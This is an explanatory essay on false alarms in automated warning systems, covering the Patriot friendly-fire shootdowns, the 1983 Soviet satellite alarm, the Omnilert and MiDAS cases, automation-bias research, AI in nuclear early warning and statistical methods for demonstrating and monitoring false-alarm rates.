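An RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The operators saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them and fired, killing both crew members.

The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the criteria were far too broad. The programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq.

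The operators had also checked whether the aircraft was friendly. Military aircraft carry a device called IFF (identification friend or foe), which answers a radio challenge with a code. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted challenge, probably because a power failure had disabled its IFF with no warning to the crew. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment, so the operators could not use it to identify the Tornado.

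The inquiry described the battery as "operating autonomously", meaning it was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery depended on a radio relay through another battery. The operators had about one minute to decide, and little information beyond what was on their screen. They had trained to recognise general types of threat, but not to identify false alarms.

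According to the Ministry of Defence, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery's crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. But if the aircraft had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. Switching off the radar would have been a milder response than firing, since anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, but it would have left the troops the battery was protecting exposed to other missiles.

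*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a US inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". If that is right, telling operators to follow procedures more carefully would not have prevented the accident.

#### The US Navy fighter

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the operators of two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The two batteries' reports came from the same type of radar and software, so they were less independent than they may have looked.

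NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command centre ordered the targeted battery to launch status, and two interceptors then launched. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic firing mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to fire them. If so, people could have understood the order as preparation when it was the final approval to fire.

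#### Few enemies among many friends

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, which is only about one for every 20,000 sorties but 18 percent of the eleven targets in these engagements.

The Defense Science Board concluded that automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, better identification equipment and better links with other air defences. The first recommendation depends on the other two, because an operator with more authority but the same limited information would still have no good way to tell a Tornado jet from a missile.

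Patriot batteries were also at risk from friendly aircraft. On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. The pilot fired at the battery, which he believed was an enemy missile site.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time, a computer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more, enough to change the warning to "missile attack". The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that he thought the alarm was false.

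#### What deceived the satellites

The Soviet satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. This was supposed to reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up that night in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds. The system had entered service only the previous year, so it may not have encountered this alignment before.

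In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reports that an investigative commission blamed software that processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. The clouds produced the light and the software failed to reject it, so the two explanations are compatible. The Soviet Union apparently launched more satellites into a different orbit to view the missile fields from a second angle.

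#### What Petrov knew

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but operators viewing the satellite's images saw no launches. Petrov also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely and expected a real one to involve far more than five missiles.

The machine could not take into account how few launches it had reported, and Petrov could do so only by luck. Forden observes that the same reflection might have produced hundreds of apparent launches, which would have removed one of Petrov's best reasons for doubt. Even with only five, he later put the chance of a real attack at 50 percent, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019).

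Ground radars could have given independent evidence, but only minutes later. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says these radars showed nothing unusual. Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he called his superiors after two minutes, when the radars could not yet have detected a real attack. If his timing is right, the lack of radar detections could not have justified his decision when he made the call, though it could have confirmed it afterwards.

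#### Where accounts differ

Podvig finds that the computer had apparently already sent the alert through the whole chain of command to the General Staff before Petrov gave his assessment. In the popular version, Petrov prevented a nuclear war by keeping the alarm from his superiors, and Forden quotes him as saying that he refused to pass the alert on.

*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from PIR Center, a Russian research institute, goes further. Relying on a retired general, Vasily Lata, it claims that the satellites were still undergoing trials and not yet part of the decision process, and that Petrov's job was to report alarms, not to analyse them. It also points out that Petrov gave conflicting accounts of whether he could use the visual operators' information. The article is hostile to Petrov, and Podvig contradicts it on one point by dating the system's formal acceptance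 to December 1982. But he agrees that Petrov had no power to launch missiles.

Podvig's main argument is that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch missiles on a warning alone. Its leaders could respond to an alarm with a "preliminary command", which prepared the forces to receive a launch order, and would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. An earlier article from Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), says there were at least three levels of assessment above Petrov's centre. It still praises Petrov's decision and acknowledges that nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack.

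Podvig's argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of that night. It also shows that the time available for a review depends partly on political choices. Soviet planners accepted the loss of many missiles in a first strike because they expected enough to survive for retaliation, which made *D* in the formula much smaller. A country that fears losing all its missiles has less time to check, even with identical sensors.

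The United States also separated launch preparations from the launch itself. In a 1980 memo reported by Time, the defence secretary assured President Carter that nobody would take an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer data.

Soviet officers also rejected false instructions. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty missile-force command centres an order to go on alert. According to Podvig, only one obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it is unclear how many centres would have hesitated over a genuine order that looked odd.

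### A snack packet and a cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert software, which searches security camera images for guns, identified his empty crisp packet as a possible weapon. About 20 minutes later, armed police arrived, ordered him to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him.

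People had reviewed the image at least twice. Omnilert told the BBC that its reviewers had verified an image resembling a gun and sent it to the school district's safety team within seconds. The principal, Katie Smith, wrote in her letter to families that the district's security department had quickly reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon.

The cancellation failed because the police response did not depend on it. The alert had also gone to the school's administrators. According to press reports, Smith did not realise that the security department had cancelled it, and told the police officer assigned to the school. The officer then called the local station for support, although Omnilert's system had marked the incident as resolved.

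This arrangement resembles 1oo2 (one-out-of-two) voting because either the security department or the principal could start the response, but neither could stop it alone. The district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the system had done what it was supposed to do by raising an alert for people to check. Her description fits the detector but not the whole process, which sent armed officers to a boy whom a reviewer had already cleared.

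The district could have sent unverified alerts only to the reviewers. If a principal needs to know immediately, the message could show that the review is still in progress. A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert and require an acknowledgement. The police dispatcher could also check the alert's current status and tell officers if it changes while they are on the way. People who see a gun must still be able to call the police directly. Smith, however, was relaying the camera's alert, so her call added no new evidence, though the police may have taken it for a separate report.

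### MiDAS and the appeal after the penalty

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), which searched for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), claimants had ten days to reply, and the system could treat a failure to reply as fraud. Many had stopped using the online accounts where the agency sent the questionnaires.

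MiDAS created some discrepancies itself. Employers reported earnings by quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. If someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven, averaging would give earnings of about $460 in every week, including the seven for which the claimant had correctly reported none.

The penalty could be four times the benefits in question, in addition to repayment. A person accused of improperly collecting $5,000 could therefore owe $25,000 plus interest, and the state could take wages and tax refunds to collect it. Claimants could appeal, but some learned of the accusation only when the state began collecting, after the appeal deadline had passed.

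Robert Charette, in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), reports what the agency found when it reviewed its decisions.

| How the agency decided | Fraud decisions reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with human involvement had fewer errors, but that involvement may not have been the reason, because the two groups probably contained different kinds of cases. Even if human involvement did reduce errors, people were still wrong 44 percent of the time, which is too often for the process to be much of a safeguard.

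The agency stopped the fully automated decisions in 2015, and Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2022. By then some people had gone through bankruptcy or years of debt, which a refund could not undo.

Waiting for confirmation would have done almost no harm here, because the state had already paid the benefits and a few more weeks of investigation would rarely have mattered. The claimant also had evidence that the computer lacked, such as the date a job ended. If the claimant didn't reply, the system should have sent the case to an investigator, because silence is weak evidence of guilt when the agency doesn't know whether the person received the question.

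### When reviewers catch errors and when they approve them

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to accept its mistakes, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads people to overlook problems the machine did not report, or to follow its advice despite evidence that the advice is wrong. The second error matters most for false alarms.

In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. Users of the aid noticed only 59 percent of the events it failed to report, compared with 97 percent for people without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, its users followed the advice about two-thirds of the time.

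Professional pilots made similar errors in a 1998 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. Those who received a false message about an engine fire shut down the engine, although the other instruments looked normal. Many later remembered supporting signs that had not been there. A reviewer's statement that everything pointed to a fire is therefore not reliable proof that they checked.

#### Experiments with AI advice

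Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | about 45% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the experts were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

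Language models can mislead doctors too. In a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors who had received training in AI diagnosed written cases with a language model's advice. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received advice with errors in half the cases. The first group scored about 85 percent on average, and the second about 73 percent. The doctors did not see the patients, which might have given them a reason to doubt the advice.

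In experiments on military decisions, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI relied on it too readily. Those who knew nothing about it tended to distrust it, and those who knew more struck a better balance. The participants were members of the public, so trained operators may behave differently.

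The opposite error, missing a real target, is also common. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search simulated luggage images for tools. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A person who reviews hundreds of false alarms may likewise dismiss a true one, which adds to the cry-wolf effect.

#### What makes a review useful

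Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better alone and to reduce it when the AI was. Adding a person to a detector that outperforms them can therefore increase errors, unless the person contributes something the detector lacks.

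To be useful, a reviewer needs separate evidence, time to examine it and permission to disagree. The MiDAS claimants had separate evidence, but the agency often decided without it. The Patriot crews were allowed to hold fire, but they had little evidence beyond the computer's classification and only a minute to find more. Petrov had the satellite images and his own judgement of what an attack would look like.

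The order in which people see information also matters. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when the software made them think first, for example by asking them to decide before it showed the advice. Users disliked these versions the most. They would also be impractical in an emergency that lasts a minute, although an operator can still look at the raw data before seeing the system's classification.

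Managers can add known false alarms to reviewers' normal work to test whether the reviewers are checking. If reviewers approve nearly all of these alarms, the review is only a formality. But the test cases must never be able to start a real response, or the test becomes a source of erroneous triggers.

### AI in nuclear early warning

Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to help officers recognise false alarms sooner. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation can process information faster, reduce accidents and give leaders more time to decide. A machine-learning model could compare infrared images, radar tracks, weather and the position of the sun within seconds. A model trained on many examples of sunlight on clouds might have rejected the reflections in 1983 before the siren sounded.

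But the model would have needed those examples, and the satellites had been in service for less than a year. A later system could have decades of peacetime records. Engineers could use them to measure false alarms but not misses, because none contains a nuclear attack. They would have to estimate misses from test launches and simulations, and a real enemy would try to attack in a way that these did not cover.

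Horowitz and colleagues also warn that neural networks can be confidently wrong when an opponent manipulates their inputs or training data. In 2019 they considered learned systems too immature to act independently in nuclear operations. Models have improved greatly since then, but records of nuclear attacks to train them on are still scarce.

If one AI model interprets both satellite and radar data, a single error in it can make the two appear to agree. Officers would therefore still need to see each sensor's data separately, as they did during the NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

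Misplaced trust could also cancel out the benefit of fewer false alarms. Podvig lists the low reliability of Soviet warning systems among the factors that reduced the danger, because operators expected malfunctions. If an AI system gave one false alarm in 30 years instead of several a year, the officers on duty would probably never have seen it make a mistake, so they might believe the false alarm when it came.

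The better case for AI is using it to question alarms. A model that could only give reasons an alarm might be false, such as a reflection or a scheduled rocket launch, could not start an alert by itself. It could still lead officers to dismiss a real attack, so they would need to check its explanation against other sensors. A named rocket launch is easier to check than an unexplained confidence score.

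States may also automate for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, presented British MPs and members of the public with an imagined Russian threat over Estonia. They found some evidence, though inconsistent, that people took a nuclear threat more seriously when a machine would carry it out. A government might therefore see the loss of human control as an advantage in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues expect that the states most willing to take such risks will be those that fear for their ability to retaliate.

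#### What states have promised

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States | A person "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
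| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress | A statement of policy that AI should not weaken safeguards such as the need for positive human action |

These are political statements or national policy, and as of October 2026 apparently no treaty bound any nuclear state to human control. Russia has not made as clear a public promise. Since 2020 its nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use on reliable data about an incoming missile attack, although Podvig cautions that this does not make launching on a warning Russia's preferred option. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia were among those that voted against it.

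The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the warning that leads to it. A president could retain full control of the launch while relying on an AI system's assessment that an attack was under way. The 2022 promises are stronger because they also cover actions critical to informing the decision. But they don't set how much time the person must have or what evidence they must see, so an officer might satisfy them by approving a computer's classification after a minute at an isolated screen.

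## Demonstrating the false-alarm rate and keeping it low in service

Whether a computer or a person has the final say, the owner of a warning system eventually has to show that it meets its specified false-alarm rate. The most direct evidence is a long record without a false alarm. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of having none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

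e^(−λ*t*) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 / *t*

A claim of fewer than one false alarm in ten years therefore needs 30 system-years of testing without a false alarm. If one occurs during the test, the calculation uses the probability of at most one, e^(−λ*t*) × (1 + λ*t*). This falls to 5 percent when λ*t* is 4.74, so the same claim needs about 47 system-years. After two false alarms, it needs 63.

As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95 percent confidence means that a system with a rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 percent chance of being true. Good systems can also fail the test. One that averages a false alarm every 20 years, half the rate the claim allows, has only a 22 percent chance of going 30 years without one.

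In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated that if a system has run for some time without failing, an observer who started with no opinion about its failure rate should give it a 50:50 chance of running as long again without failing. By the same formula, a system that has run for 30 years without a false alarm still has a 25 percent chance of one in the next ten years.

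### Adding up many installations

Thirty installations can collect 30 system-years in one year, and 100 installations can do it in 110 days. In the plant with 200 safety functions, each function is allowed one spurious trip in 400 years, which would take 1,200 years to demonstrate for a single function. If the functions are alike, their operating time can be pooled, and the plant accumulates 1,200 function-years in six years. If they differ, six years without a spurious trip support only the limit for the plant as a whole.

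Adding together the installations' operating time assumes that they fail independently, which is doubtful when they all run the same software. A date error or a faulty update could set them all off at once. For causes like these, 100 installations running for 110 days provide only as much evidence as one, and the upper limit is about ten false alarms a year. The 110 days may also fall outside winter.

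Installations with identical software can also have different false-alarm rates. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that one user of a program may often enter inputs that trigger a fault while another rarely does. An absence of false alarms from seismometers in the desert is therefore weak evidence that a seismometer in a town will raise few.

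### Counting false alarms and misses

Owners can count false alarms during ordinary operation. The missile-warning system that decides every 10 seconds has 3.16 million chances a year to raise one. Misses are much harder to measure because they can occur only during real events. Showing with the same 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 percent of events takes about 300 real events without a miss. If attacks came once a century, observing 300 would take 30,000 years, so engineers have to rely on test launches and simulations.

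False alarms are harder to count when the system acts on its alarms. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a crash. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, using data from before it began. The result depends partly on how the analysts model other drivers' behavior.

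The log also has to show whether each error was a false alarm or a miss. Salako and Muhammad analysed a monitor that can interrupt a self-driving car, and found that an assessor whose log records only "failures" can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when interpreting it cautiously. In their invented example of a detailed log, 50,000 decisions include two false alarms and two misses. At ten decisions a second, that log would cover only 83 minutes of driving.

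### Replay, fault injection, simulation and shadow operation

Engineers can gather evidence faster, or with less danger, in four other ways.

| Method | What engineers do | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Run the system on stored sensor data | How often it would have given false alarms in past conditions | Conditions missing from the records, and any effect of an alarm on later events |
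| Fault injection | Deliberately corrupt readings, messages or memory | Whether the system stops a particular fault | How often the fault occurs, and faults nobody thought to inject |
| Simulation | Create artificial situations | Responses to rare or dangerous events | Differences between the simulator and the world |
| Shadow operation | Run the system on live data with its outputs disconnected | False alarms from real sensors in current conditions | Faults in the output equipment, people's responses, and rare conditions |

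Replaying recorded data is the quickest way to test a system on years of ordinary conditions, but engineers must leave out the records they used to train the system or choose its threshold. Otherwise the test measures how well they fitted the system to those records.

If engineers know how often a fault occurs, they can inject it deliberately instead of waiting years for it to occur in service. Suppose a communications fault corrupts ten messages a year, and the system rejects all of 300 corrupted messages that engineers inject. The 95 percent upper limit on the share it lets through is 3/300, or 1 percent, so this fault should cause at most one false alarm in ten years. An afternoon of injection gives the same limit as 30 years of waiting, but only for this fault and only if the injected messages resemble real ones. Engineers also have to think of the right fault to inject. For example,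 injecting spikes 1.2 seconds apart could have exposed the flaw behind the Qantas 72 accident.

Cheap computing has made very long simulations practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) counted this as progress when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but warned that doubt then shifts to the software that runs the tests and the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. A simulator that never reproduces sunlight on high clouds could run for a million simulated years without producing the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

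Shadow operation avoids that problem by using live data. *Controlled Update of Software Components using Concurrent Exection of Patched and Unpatched* (2021) describes a similar arrangement for web applications, where users interact with the old version while the new one runs beside it. Engineers first identify the differences they expect, so that they can notice any others. In a warning system, they could investigate every alarm that only one version gives.

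A shadow system might not reveal a fault like NORAD's in June 1980, because that fault was in the equipment that sent warnings out. Engineers also have to make sure that the shadow system's outputs are disconnected, or the trial could send a false alarm.

### Where testing becomes impractical

One false alarm in ten years is about one in 88,000 hours. Testing can demonstrate that rate if the owner has enough installations, but some systems need failure rates thousands of times lower. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long, on average, a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would have to be tested before it failed once.

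| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these tests would give only a rough estimate, because one failure is very little data. Butler and Finelli add that a manufacturer can rarely test more than ten of these computers because they are so expensive.

Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement can still require an impractically long test. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on a program whose failure probability had fallen below one in 1,000 per input after six corrections. They estimated that it would need 23 corrections to reach the flight computer's target, and that finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

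Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a military command system, where almost 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first, so the remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Zhao, like Littlewood and Strigini, cites data on large IBM programs showing that about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years.

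Voting among independently written programs doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, any two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that the true rate could be once in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse, and a century of testing would probably still show no joint failure.

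Given these results, an owner can hope to demonstrate a rate of one false warning in ten years, but not one false missile launch in a million years. Littlewood and Strigini object when writers, including some of their own supporters, treat their argument as a universal limit, because what an engineer can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in some useful cases, and may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard.

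When testing cannot demonstrate the required rate, designers can require less of the software. Under British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add a separate safety mechanism. To prevent false triggers, designers can similarly require a matching signal from a separate device before the action can start.

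### Adding what engineers already believe

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation assumes an observer with no prior opinion, so it is pessimistic about a system that experienced engineers have designed carefully and analysed in detail. A Bayesian calculation can take that design and analysis into account, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify.

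According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below some value. The method then considers every prior distribution that fits this belief and uses the one least favourable to the claim.

Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the false-alarm rate is no higher than *ε*, and wants to claim that it is below a less demanding limit, *b*. In the least favourable case, the rate is either exactly *ε* or just above *b*. After *t* years without a false alarm, the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least:

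*θ* × e^(−*εt*) / (*θ* × e^(−*εt*) + (1 − *θ*) × e^(−*bt*))

The table applies this to a claim of fewer than one false alarm in ten years. The assessor starts out believing that the rate is no higher than one false alarm per century.

| Starting confidence | Clean system-years needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 |
| 80% | 17 |
| 90% | 8 |

The saving is large if the starting confidence is justified. Past projects provide some basis for it, but not much. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula by which a team whose last ten systems all met their targets has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding with the next. The formula applies only if the new system is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of that similarity for software.

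*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make the required testing feasible for self-driving cars if confidence is already fairly high. The method cannot make testing feasible for the lowest failure rates. Even if testers start out 90 percent confident that the rate is ten times better than the claim, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours would take 830 million failure-free hours, or about 95,000 years.

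Later versions of the method relax the assumption that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that consecutive failures require even more testing afterwards. This matters for false alarms because a persistent fault can cause many in quick succession.

#### Applying the calculations to AI

Salako and Muhammad extended conservative Bayesian inference to learned classifiers by treating false alarms and misses as separate probabilities. For language models, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses a simpler calculation that treats each response as an independent trial. This makes models easy to compare, but Zhao warns that dependent tests can provide far less information than the same number of independent ones.

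Suppose a language model that sorts patients' messages raises no false alarms on 3,000 non-urgent ones. If those are independent examples of the clinic's messages, the upper limit on the false-alarm probability is one in 1,000. If they are ten rewordings each of 300 messages, and the model classifies all versions of a message the same way, the limit is ten times higher, at one in 100.

The test messages must also match the clinic's own mix of messages. Developers fill many benchmarks with difficult cases to expose weaknesses, so Zhao argues that a benchmark score alone cannot establish how often a model will fail for a particular user. An engineer can test extra difficult cases, but then has to weight the results by how often each kind of case occurs at the clinic.

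### After an update

A record without false alarms is evidence only for the software version that produced it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires tests to use the same software version that the claim covers. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a correction can invalidate earlier evidence, because it may introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. The only way they see to gain high confidence that a correction has done no harm is to run the new version for a long time.

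Conventional software does not always need to be fully remeasured after an update. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* divides a program into its possible execution paths and remeasures only those the update affects. Retraining a neural network usually changes weights that contribute to every output, so engineers cannot limit remeasurement in this way. For example, a model retrained to recognise snow may begin to raise false alarms in fog.

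Regression tests can recover part of the lost evidence. Engineers run the old and new versions on stored cases, including ordinary conditions, past false alarms and real events, and investigate every difference. If the new version adds no false alarms on *n* representative cases, the 95 percent upper limit on the probability of an extra false alarm per case is 3/*n*. For the missile-warning system, showing at this confidence level that the new version adds at most one false alarm in ten years would take about 95 million recorded decisions, or 30 years of data. A computer replaying 1,000 decisions a second could process them in 26 hours, but few owners have 30 years of records from comparable sensors.

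These tests can't rule out new errors in conditions missing from the records. The engineer also has to recalculate any conformal threshold, because the new model's scores may have a different distribution. The engineer can then test the new version in shadow operation, under current conditions, before it controls anything.

The owner can then release the new version gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe a method in which safe driving by a small fleet increases confidence enough to justify a larger one. A gradual release limits the harm from a bad update, but the small fleet may not encounter the rare condition that causes the harm. Monthly updates also leave little time to collect evidence about any one version.

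### Keeping count in service

Sensors age and conditions change, so the owner has to keep measuring the false-alarm rate after the system enters service. Staff should log every alarm, including those they dismiss within seconds, with the sensor readings, software version, threshold and eventual outcome. They need a fixed definition of a real event, because a hospital that changes its definition of sepsis also changes its measured false-alarm rate. If nobody can establish whether an alarm was true, the cautious choice is to count it as false when calculating the upper limit on the rate.

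False alarms may be too rare to reveal a problem in time, so staff should also count near-alarms, which are false signals that only a late barrier stopped. ShakeAlert needs at least four stations to agree, so three stations reporting the same non-existent earthquake would be a near-alarm. Suppose a system should give one false alarm in ten years, and its last barrier stops 95 percent of the false signals that reach it. About two false signals should reach that barrier each year. If that rises to six a year, staff can notice within a year or two, whereas they might wait more than three years for the first false alarm.

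The owner should decide in advance how many near-alarms will trigger a review. If near-alarms average two a year, a limit of five would cause an unnecessary review in about one year in 19. If the true average rose to six, that limit would have about a 72 percent chance of triggering a review within a year. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more unnecessary reviews.

False alarms themselves need a much lower limit. The owner should investigate each one, and should question the claimed rate if a second occurs within three years. If the true rate is one in ten years, the chance of two or more in a given three-year period is less than 4 percent.

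Investigators should look for every condition that contributed to a false alarm, not only a broken part. They then have to verify the correction, preferably by recreating the original fault and confirming that the system now stops it, then checking whether near-alarms become less frequent. If they can't reproduce the fault, they can still test whether the new barrier stops the false message that the fault produced. Waiting is a poor test, since 30 more years would have to pass without a false alarm to support a rate of one in ten years.

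#### NORAD in 1985

Correcting known causes of false alarms does not guarantee a low overall rate. In September 1985, GAO told a House subcommittee that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the false alerts of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped".

The testimony doesn't show that the corrections failed, because it doesn't give the number of false events or their causes. Other faults may have caused the later events, and the rate may have fallen. Without counts from before and after, nobody could tell how much the corrections had helped.

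GAO also reported that NORAD's computers and those at three other command centres processed data differently, so the same input could lead to different assessments. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, but about half of the differences remained. The NORAD system's functions were also poorly separated, which made its software hard to change.

The Defense Department had promised to replace the computers by 1987, but by 1985 it had pushed the expected date back to at least 1992. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reports that after almost eight years of development, no phase of the five modernisation programmes was in operation. An owner who plans to remove a fault by replacing the system therefore needs a way to limit false alarms if the replacement is late.

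### The safety case

A safety case is an argument, based on all this evidence, for a specific claim. For the missile-warning system, the claim might be that version 5 gives fewer than one false alarm in ten years at specified sites. Replayed data, fault injection and shadow operation would each support part of that claim. The argument has to cover how these results combine, since a replay and a shadow trial with no false alarms may both have missed the same rare weather.

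The case must also state its assumptions, some of which cannot be tested before the system enters service. The National Academies give the example of a detector for unfamiliar inputs, whose measured error rate is valid only if future unfamiliar inputs resemble the examples engineers used to test it. The safety standard UL 4600 addresses such uncertainty with safety performance indicators, which Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, describes as a way to detect departures from safe operation. For a self-learning system, he also recommends comparing each new adjustment with the original version.

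The missile-warning case could link its assumptions to measurements like these:

| Assumption | What staff watch | Response if it no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Current conditions resemble the test data | Sensor readings by site and season | Repeat the tests with recent data |
| Sites rarely give false alarms together | Alarms and near-alarms that coincide | Stop counting the sites as independent |
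| All sites run the tested version | Version number in every log entry | Restore the tested version or test the new one |
| The last barrier stops 95 percent of false signals | Results of regular fault injection | Repair the barrier and add a temporary check |

Each measurement needs a limit and a named person with authority to act when the system exceeds it. Suppose two false signals a year still reach the last barrier, but regular tests show that it now stops only 80 percent of them. The expected rate is then four false alarms in ten years instead of one. The named person can require a second officer to confirm every warning until engineers repair the barrier.
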